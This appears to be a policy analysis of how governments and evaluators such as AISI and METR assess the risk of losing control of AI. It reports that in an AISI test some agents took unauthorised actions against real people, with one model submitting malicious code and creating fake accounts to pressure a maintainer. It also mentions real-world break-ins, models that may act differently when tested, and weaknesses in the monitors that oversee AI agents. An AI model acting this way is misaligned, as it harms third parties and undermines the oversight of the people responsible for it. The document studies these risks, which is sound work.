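The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September, concentrates on discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy, and calls for an AI bill and a new regulator. In its announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee points out that regulators can't test AI systems before release or block dangerous ones, and that AISI has no statutory power. The committee wants high-risk systems to need prior approval.

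That announcement leaves out the committee's most drastic recommendation. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, quotes the report as saying that the bill would prohibit developing or providing very powerful systems, such as superintelligence, "which risk causing widespread and very serious harm". The committee's concerns include the capacity to evade human control. Unlike Britain's present rules, the ban would cover development as well as use. But someone would still have to decide which systems pose such a risk, and the committee left the exact list of banned practices to a public consultation.

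The committee also wants the bill to give full effect to the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which Britain has signed but not ratified. Ratifying it would oblige Britain to assess whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or ban, though the convention largely exempts research on systems not yet available for use. Narayan told the committee that he saw no significant obstacles to ratification, though it would take a great deal of work.

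Ministers owed the committee a reply by 14 November. Three days later they had not sent one, and the leaders of ten organisations complained to Burnham in a letter reproduced in the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). The government replied on 20 November, stressing the role of existing specialist regulators. That does not address the committee's central complaint, because those regulators cannot stop a release. By convention, ministers must answer a select committee, but they don't have to persuade it, and no court will judge whether their reasons are good enough.

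### A duty to assess

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the US government to assess and prepare for global catastrophic and existential risks, though these duties do not restrict AI developers. The Act defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction. The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency must coordinate an assessment of these risks for the next 30 years, with expert estimates of their likelihood and severity. The listed threats include those from emerging technologies, whether deliberate or accidental. Officials must also explain what limits their ability to assess the risks. The Department of Homeland Security must then add a strategy for protecting civilians in a catastrophe to federal operational plans, test the strategy in an exercise and send recommendations to Congress.

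In October 2024, RAND researchers led by Henry Willis published the *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, which covers AI, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. They found that AI could amplify the other risks, destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure, and possibly leave humans disempowered. They expected the risk from AI to grow over the coming decade but considered its size highly uncertain.

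The Act shows that a legislature can make officials examine extinction risk without first agreeing on its probability. But the 2024 assessment predates the incidents of summer 2026, and the next is not due until the early 2030s. American courts have also been unwilling to review the quality of reports that agencies must submit to Congress, so a poor assessment might have no legal consequences.

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 imposes a stronger duty. It commits ministers to a legal target and requires them to tell Parliament how they will meet it. In 2022 the High Court ruled that the government's net zero strategy was unlawful, partly because the minister had approved it without enough information about how much each policy would cut emissions. Parliament could similarly require an annual assessment of the risk of losing control of AI, and require the minister to give reasons for adopting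 or rejecting each measure that AISI recommends. A judge could then check whether the minister had considered the evidence, without deciding whether the risk of extinction was 0.01% or 10%.

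## Can officials assess the technical risk themselves?

Officials can already measure much of what a frontier model can do if its developer lets them test it. They can see much less of what companies do with unreleased models, and AISI thinks some of the risks now arise before release. No state body appears to have published an estimate of the probability of extinction from AI.

### How AISI works

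Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced AISI at the Bletchley summit. He had met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind earlier in 2023, and he recalled that the pace of development "was surprising even to them", according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak argued that companies should not judge their own work. AISI has no statutory powers. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its staff are civil servants working under a minister, unlike those of an independent regulator. In 2025 it had a budget of roughly £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

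AISI gets models through voluntary agreements, usually shortly before release. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. It focuses on hacking, chemical and biological dangers, criminal misuse, and systems that act on their own. Testers often switch off some of a model's safety filters to find out what the model could do for someone who got past them. They also attack the filters separately, and found weaknesses in every system they tested.

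AISI's results can reach ministers quickly. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, has also served as the prime minister's adviser on AI. In April 2026, AISI's tests showed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). The same month, two ministers warned business leaders in an open letter that AI models were becoming capable of hacking work that used to require rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, *AI cyber threats*, 2026).

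### Access by invitation

Narayan had called AISI's access to unreleased models unmatched in the world, but by September 2026 it was clear how much this depended on goodwill. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, noted that Anthropic had never before left AISI out of pre-release evaluations. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the matter with Andy Burnham in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

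Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them, "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic then held back a second model, according to Kelly (2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI would keep its pre-release access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Anthropic told MPs in December that it greatly valued its work with AISI.

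The interruption lasted only weeks, but Britain had no legal means of ending it. Either a company or its home government could shut the testers out.

During a longer interruption, AISI could still have tested open-weight models, which anyone can download. On its website, AISI reports that two recent open models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI could therefore have followed the general trend in hacking ability, several months late. But it could not have learned whether a particular closed model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

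#### The American and European assessors

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which signed voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. An AISI post from October 2026 names a partner called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which seems to be CAISI under a newer name. Congress has not given it the power to demand a model, though the September episode suggests that a White House request can work almost as well as a law. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI in August but did not publish it. Outsiders therefore can't check whether it covers loss of control.

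Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission, through its AI Office, can demand a developer's documents. If those aren't enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can demand access to the model, including the source code, and appoint independent experts to examine it. A developer that refuses can be fined. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2026, so there is little record to judge them by.

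| Body | How it gets a model | Can it compel access? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (Britain) | Agreements with companies | No | No |
| CAISI (United States) | Agreements with companies | Not by law | No |
| AI Office (European Union) | Documents from the developer, then access on demand | Yes, for models on the EU market | No approval needed beforehand, but the Commission can order a model's restriction or withdrawal |

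Europe's formal powers are much stronger, but they mainly cover models that a company puts on the market. A company could use a powerful model internally for months, to write code and run experiments for the next one, before the AI Office had a clear right to examine it. AISI raised the same problem in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), warning that progress had outpaced several of the practices for managing risk, especially now that risks emerge during development. But it said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and wanted to contribute to an industry-wide effort. In November, Burnham likewise offered AISI's evaluations to companies without requiring them to accept.

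Testing just before release can catch a model that customers would misuse. But like regulation at the point of use, it would come too late if a model escaped, or helped to build a more dangerous successor, before its developer decided to sell it.

### The letter of 29 November

AISI's four-page letter to Burnham is the clearest public example of a state assessor advising a head of government on loss of control. Its director, Henry de Zoete, and its director of research, Nate Burnikell, signed it. The extracts that Politics.co.uk, Byrne and The Straits Times published contain these main findings:

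- AI companies are using AI to build their next models, and there is evidence that this is speeding up development.
- It is highly uncertain how far this will go, including whether AI could build more capable AI without any human involvement.
- Capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that they believed this but remained "highly uncertain".
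- Current safety techniques have significant limitations, and "there is no reliable evidence" that they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Nobody, in other words, has shown how to ensure that such a system consistently acts as intended.
- Clear evidence of a sharp acceleration may become available only once it is under way.

These findings rest on very different kinds of evidence. AISI itself measured how quickly models are improving at hacking. Narayan told Parliament that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every five months, which replaced an earlier figure of eight months (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). The change raises the growth over a year from about 2.8-fold to about 5.3-fold. A ministry that had planned its cyber defences around the older figure would have been badly out of date.

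AISI can't measure in the same way how much AI is speeding up the companies' own research, because the evidence is inside the companies. They publish figures on how much of their code and research AI produces, and the evaluator METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Anthropic has refused to show MPs the parts it redacted from METR's report. White (2026), who runs Anthropic's British operations, told Byrne's committee on 4 December that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

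Companies using AI to speed up their research could explain AISI's faster hacking trend, but so could more computing power or better training data. On the day Burnham released the letter, AISI published *Technical primer*, which sets out what evidence would help governments and the public track AI's role in AI research. This suggests that AISI doesn't yet have all of that evidence. The primer also explains that people still set research priorities, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

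The finding about safety techniques is easier to trust, even though it concerns an absence of evidence, because AISI has tested many companies' safeguards itself. A developer with convincing proof that its methods would work on much stronger systems would also have a strong reason to show it to the government.

AISI's leaders drew on all this material when they warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to control them. Their judgement is more independent than a company's because they had no model to sell, but some of their evidence came from the companies. If the companies had exaggerated how much AI speeds up their work, perhaps to impress investors, or understated it to avoid regulation, AISI might not have been able to tell. Access to the companies' internal records would do more to fix this than hiring more testers.

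AISI also didn't control whether the public saw its advice. Burnham chose to make the letter public when he was about to announce policies it supported. He would not have had to release a letter that embarrassed him.

### Why a government needs its own experts

Some judgements about AI require secrets that only a state holds. When Britain set up the institute, it argued in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that only governments could run evaluations related to national security, because these "require access to very sensitive knowledge". To tell whether a model's advice about a weapon would work, a tester may need classified information that no government would give a software company. This is a strong argument for governments to assess misuse in-house, but a weaker one for loss of control, where the important secrets belong to the companies.

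Officials also work for the public, whereas a company's employees may gain from a model's release. But AISI's department has a second aim, which is to promote economic growth. When an MP asked whether the risk modelling for frontier AI was adequate, Narayan replied in March 2026 that AISI worked with government experts to ensure that AI "delivers on its potential for UK growth". A minister who is trying to attract AI companies to Britain has a reason to prefer reassuring advice, which is an argument for giving the institute a statutory footing and the right to publish. This doesn't show that anyone has pressured AISI's testers, and the November letter was not reassuring.

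The most persuasive argument for in-house expertise is that a government without experts can't tell good outside advice from bad. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it was restricting Claude Mythos because the model was so good at hacking. This might have been responsible caution or good marketing, but AISI had tested the model itself, so ministers didn't have to guess. The government needs the same skills even if it hires outsiders to do the testing, because someone has to choose the contractors, set the questions and notice when an answer doesn't follow from the data.

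Most countries can't build an institute like AISI alone. Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said in April that many other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from AISI's work, and Burnham has since offered them its expertise. A small country that accepted the offer would still need a few people of its own to judge the results.

### Staff, politics and secrecy

AISI advertised research posts in 2025 at up to about £145,000, which is high for the civil service, but leading AI companies paid experienced researchers several times as much. Some people will take the lower salary because they want the work, and AISI has recruited well from these companies. Leung came from OpenAI, and AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

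People also move from government to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Sunak became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft the same year. In a September 2026 letter published by UK Parliament, the chair of a Commons committee objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a "global lobbying role" at Anthropic while chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. That public research agency is separate from AISI.

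An official who hopes to work for a company may hesitate to criticise it, though none of this proves that anyone softened an assessment. A government that refused to hire from the laboratories would lose many of the people who understand the models best. A more sensible policy would be to require staff to declare their interests and to wait before joining a company whose models they had tested.

Ministers can also change what the testers look for. In February 2025 the British government replaced "Safety" in the institute's name with "Security" and dropped bias and freedom of speech from its work, but kept loss of control. Kyle, then the technology secretary, told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. Four months later the Trump administration took "Safety" out of the American institute's name, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary,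 complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The renamed institute, CAISI, continued to work on cyber, biological and chemical dangers. A future minister who thought the risk of extinction was a hoax could tell either body to stop studying loss of control.

Parliament has had trouble overseeing AISI. In another letter that UK Parliament published, in September 2026, a committee chair complained that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting and had then proposed a date when MPs would be away. AISI also says on its website that it can't publish the full scope of its methods because the work is sensitive. Secrecy is reasonable for a test that would show someone how to build a weapon, but it means the public has to take some of the results on trust. A small group of MPs or outside scientists with security clearance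 could check those results without publishing anything dangerous.

### When the assessor's own test went wrong

AISI has also had a testing accident, described in its *Incident Report* of 4 August 2026. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. Staff had been giving AI agents a hacking challenge, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. They ran the challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

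In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to AISI's follow-up study, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). AISI has since tightened the security of its tests and examined why the models ignored their limits.

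The accident shows that an assessor can create the danger it is looking for. AISI was testing under deliberately permissive conditions, so the proportion of bad runs is weak evidence about ordinary use. But this kind of test depends on such conditions, and they will become more hazardous as models improve. Official testers will need security designed for a model that may try to escape, much as a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses plans for leaks.

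A short test can also easily miss bad behaviour. If every run had the same 8% chance of going wrong, a team that ran the challenge only ten times would have about a 43% chance of seeing nothing unusual. For behaviour that appears once in 1,000 runs, testers would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A few days of access before release may not be enough for that, and a model that behaved well only because it recognised the test could pass any number of runs.

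AISI handled the aftermath better than the law required. It disclosed the accident within a week and later published an analysis of the causes.

### No official probability

The published extracts from AISI's letter give no probability of loss of control or extinction. Britain's Government Office for Science examined existential risk in *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023) and concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to rule it out, but it gave no probability either. RAND's 2024 assessment for the American government called the size of the AI risk highly uncertain.

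An official figure could do harm if it gave a guess the authority of the state, and ministers who disliked it might press for a lower one. AISI's measurements are evidence about whether AI could acquire dangerous abilities, and its incident is evidence about whether models stay within their limits. Neither shows how likely a system that escaped control would be to kill every human.

AISI could instead publish forecasts of nearer milestones, such as the probability that, within two years, a model will be able to evade its developer's monitoring, or that a company will automate most of its research. After two years, Parliament could see how good AISI's judgement was.

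## How far can governments rely on the companies' own assessments?

Governments can reasonably accept a company's account of what a released model can do, because outsiders can repeat the tests. They have much less reason to accept its assurances about unreleased models or its estimate of how fast AI is improving AI, because most of that evidence stays inside the company. During 2026 the evaluator METR repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that the present danger was low, but found that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this.

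### How a company judges its own models

A safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is a company's own document on how it will manage severe risks. These documents set capability thresholds, such as the ability to give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon, and describe the safeguards a model needs once it reaches them. Staff test each new model against the thresholds. If a model has reached one, or staff can't rule that out, the company adds protections such as filters that block dangerous answers. Executives then decide whether to release the model.

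Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which argue that the danger from its models is acceptably low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Its case on misalignment consists of eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If such misalignment had gone unnoticed, Anthropic thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment, which might catch mistakes but adds little assurance when Claude's own trustworthiness is in question.

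Companies write these thresholds and can change them. In the August report, Anthropic listed changes it had made since its previous report to its thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) recounts a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety campaigner, that the third version of the policy dropped a commitment to slow down or stop if Anthropic couldn't give enough assurance about the risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed the flexibility. He may be right, but if a company can change its framework under pressure, a government can't treat the framework as a limit on what the company will do.

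### What the law makes companies disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They have 15 days to tell the state's emergency office about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They must also regularly send that office a summary of the risks from using their models internally, which testing before release can miss.

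The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Even for the smallest company covered, that is 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with the European Union's maximum of 3%. The Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. Companies may remove trade secrets from what they publish if they describe the kind of material they removed and keep the full version for five years.

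The Act also largely lets each company decide what its framework says, and a vague framework is harder to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the Act by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. It also creates an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator. Neither state requires an outside audit.

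The European Union goes further. Under the code of practice that accompanies its AI Act, a developer sends the AI Office its safety framework and a report on each of its most capable models. It also agrees to have outsiders evaluate each model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance with the Act another way. Because the public may see only a summary of these documents, European officials should know more than other governments. They could not impose fines until August.

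### Anthropic's risk reports

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its own staff used the model. METR (2026) objected in May that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that appeared later, including METR's own tests of the model. A minister reading only Anthropic's report could not have known that its conclusion was right.

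*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic raised its estimate of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in its August report. Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in the filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and revised its earlier judgement of that risk. It deserves credit for disclosing the gap, but anyone who had relied on its earlier assurances had relied partly on filters that Anthropic didn't know were incomplete.

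In October, METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

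A finding of low risk that depends on a model's limited capabilities can go out of date quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned without anyone knowing, a 1% chance that such a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and a 40% chance that the safeguards would fail. The overall risk is 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.4, or 0.02%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being capable enough, the risk rises to 1%, even though its alignment and the safeguards are no worse. A government therefore shouldn't apply a finding of low risk in July to the following spring's models.

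#### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

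Anthropic's statement was close to the truth but misleading about how sure the company was. That mattered because Anthropic's policy includes an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

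### What Anthropic kept from the public

METR published its own estimate of the speed-up on the same day as that review. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, reading internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

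The main published evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but only 1.4 times as fast when METR includes other companies' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause.

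Outsiders could easily have missed the change of pace. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change. The trend is clear only when unreleased models are included, and only the company has a complete record of those.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of progress in algorithms, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't examine METR's reasons.

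The gap matters a great deal for government planning. Two years to train inspectors and pass a law at the old pace would shrink to about 18 months at 1.3 times that pace and eight months at three times. The redacted evidence might narrow that range, and the details of bottlenecks are directly relevant to whether the acceleration will continue. A minister with only the public version has to plan for the whole range or trust METR's central estimate.

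Anthropic says it made the redactions because the evidence could speed up other developers. This is a serious concern, since publishing ways to do AI research faster could make the race more dangerous. But it is a much weaker reason not to show the evidence to a few officials in confidence, and Anthropic has refused to give the redacted parts to British MPs. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena the company, and Mowshowitz agrees.

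Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. The reason may have been innocent, but a government that wanted to know whether Anthropic's use of computing power matched its public concern about safety would have to rely on the company's own account.

### The evaluators' terms, and who pays them

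METR's access to Anthropic has grown quickly. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues saw only the internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. In the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public, but METR could tell readers that material had been redacted and whether the findings depended on it. Without that right, readers would not have known how much they were missing.

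On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive access like an employee's. The team's six members have company equipment, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can still require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into them, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) explains. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

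In mid-November, OpenAI announced its own arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will each work inside the company on an agreed set of questions. They will publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Even a short delay could matter if the finding concerned a model that staff were already using to build the next one.

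METR relies on donations. It has taken no money from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier companies' employees, though it uses large amounts of free computing credit from AI companies. It lists AISI among its supporters and earns a small income from a contract with the European AI Office. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in new commitments, announced in August. METR could therefore survive losing any one company's goodwill.

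Other evaluators have commercial ties. Accenture and Anthropic formed a joint business group in December 2025 to sell Claude to large companies, which is in tension with Anthropic's rule that evaluators shouldn't depend on it financially. Accenture is big enough that it hardly depends on Anthropic, but it gains when Claude sells. Goodfire has a different conflict, because Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, invested in it in 2025.

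#### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those people. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that METR is too small and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Anthropic likens its evaluators to examiners who work inside banks, but a bank can't tell its examiner to leave.

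Gyges was writing in September, before METR's autumn reviews, which do not look like the work of a friendly auditor. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to a member of the November team, who turned it down. METR had a colleague without that conflict review the member's work. The objection about authority is much harder to answer. METR itself noted that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. A reviewer in that position can still be honest, but it has a reason to withhold some criticism.

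Outside scrutiny has turned up things that the companies missed. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems, and reported three. While gathering files for METR, Anthropic's staff found transcripts that the search had missed, which led them to a fourth. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. METR's staff have also spent three weeks at Anthropic and three at OpenAI attacking the systems that monitor AI agents, and found new weaknesses at both. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected live systems, but METR has not verified that.

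### Profit, and the claim that warnings are marketing

The case for relying on companies is that they know the most about their own models. Their researchers observe a model throughout its training, have its full records and can run experiments that outsiders can't afford. Many also care about the danger, and a catastrophe would kill them too.

The companies' assessors also work for businesses that earn money by releasing models and lose ground to rivals by waiting. This is likely to affect an honest assessment in subtle ways. Staff may examine a reassuring result less closely than an alarming one, or choose the more comfortable of two accurate descriptions. Anthropic first gave Congress the more comfortable explanation of Claude's break-ins, in a letter on Calvin's list that described them as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". It later retreated from the letter,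 and in its September analysis it judged the models' behaviour misaligned.

Amodei answers that Anthropic has often put safety ahead of profit, with steps such as supporting SB 53, adopting strict biological safeguards and delaying the release of Mythos. These steps are good evidence that the company will make some sacrifices for safety. They also make deliberate deception less likely, but they don't show that any particular estimate of the risk is right.

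Some critics distrust the companies' warnings as well as their reassurances. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI research team Google Brain, said in 2023 that large technology companies were promoting fears of extinction to bring about regulation that would hurt their competitors. Others think the warnings serve as advertising because they make the companies' products seem powerful. OpenAI's handling of its language model GPT-2 is a partial precedent. In 2019 the company held the model back because of possible misuse, which brought it enormous publicity, and then released it in full nine months later without any evident disaster.

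The theory that warnings about AI are marketing best fits executives who describe a distant danger while selling the product, and it fits badly with warnings from people who leave. Jacob Coxon resigned before accusing both of his former employers of gambling with people's lives. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition, but he didn't know it would when he refused. Evan Hubinger still works at Anthropic, but his statement that the company has no plan for aligning superintelligence is unlikely to attract customers.

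A sincere warning can still be mistaken. The self-selection that Narayanan and Kapoor suspect among AI researchers may affect company staff too, and colleagues may reinforce one another's fears. Ministers should treat a warning from staff as a strong reason to examine the evidence behind it, but they shouldn't adopt the staff's probability estimate. The theory that these warnings are marketing is no reason to skip that examination, because an inspector with access to the records is the person most likely to find out if executives are exaggerating.

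### Which claims an outsider can check

| Company's claim | Can an outsider check it? | What has happened so far |
|---|---|---|
| A released model can or can't do a certain task | Yes, by repeating the test, unless the model hides its ability | AISI and METR run their own tests |
| Filters prevent misuse | Partly, by attacking them | An eleven-month gap at Anthropic went unnoticed |
| Monitoring would catch a misbehaving agent inside the company | Only by invitation | METR found weaknesses at Anthropic and OpenAI |
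| AI is speeding up research by a certain amount | Only by invitation, and the public can't check the result | METR estimated a factor of about two; Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence |
| The company's records contain no other serious incidents | Only with access to the records | Anthropic missed a case in its first search |
| A certain share of computing power goes to safety | No | Anthropic dropped METR's planned check |
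| Much more capable models will remain under control | No, and the companies can't yet show it either | AISI found no reliable evidence that present methods will be adequate |

Access to a company's records would help with every row except the last, where the missing evidence doesn't exist yet. Evaluators also need the right skills and access to enough of the system. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, warned in October that results can't be compared when reviewers use inconsistent methods. She added that testing a model without the software around it can give the wrong answer, because better software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

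Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A government could keep METR's working methods but make access a legal duty and appoint the evaluators itself. It could also require companies to show a few cleared officials whatever they remove from the public version. A minister could then learn whether the speed-up was nearer 1.3 or 3 without any rival learning how Anthropic achieved it.

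## What can academic experts settle, and what must elected officials decide?

Academic experts can tell a government what the published evidence shows and what it leaves unresolved. Elected officials must decide how much danger to accept, because the answer depends on how the public weighs a possible catastrophe against the benefits of AI. These questions are hard to separate because every estimate of the probability of extinction so far rests partly on judgement.

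### The expert panels

The British government asked Yoshua Bengio to chair the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio and the writing team decide what it contains. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate people to an advisory panel, which comments on drafts but has no veto. Canada nominated its chief science adviser and Brazil nominated a university professor, according to the membership list in the UK government's notice about the report. The 2026 edition lists China, but not the United States, among the nominating countries.

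Bengio and colleagues handle disagreement by describing the rival views. They trace the dispute over loss of control to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will behave and where people will use them. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control, but found too little evidence to tell whether the early signs seen in laboratories would grow into such a risk. They don't say how many contributors hold each view, but the senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, so the team consulted both sides.

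The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, as Shein (2026) reports in *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years, with the United States voting against. Members may not take instructions from any government. The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) finds that the risk of losing control of AI systems grows significantly as people give them more freedom to act, and that present methods of oversight can't adequately manage it. The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Readers therefore can't tell whether any members disagreed unless the report says so, and the passage on loss of control mentions no dissent.

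In September the panel published a brief on the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the panel's conclusion that stopping those agents was "no assurance" that people can reliably control AI agents today. The panel didn't predict a severe loss of control, but it didn't treat the uncertainty as evidence that agents will stay controllable either. Bengio, who co-chairs this panel too, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together in a real system.

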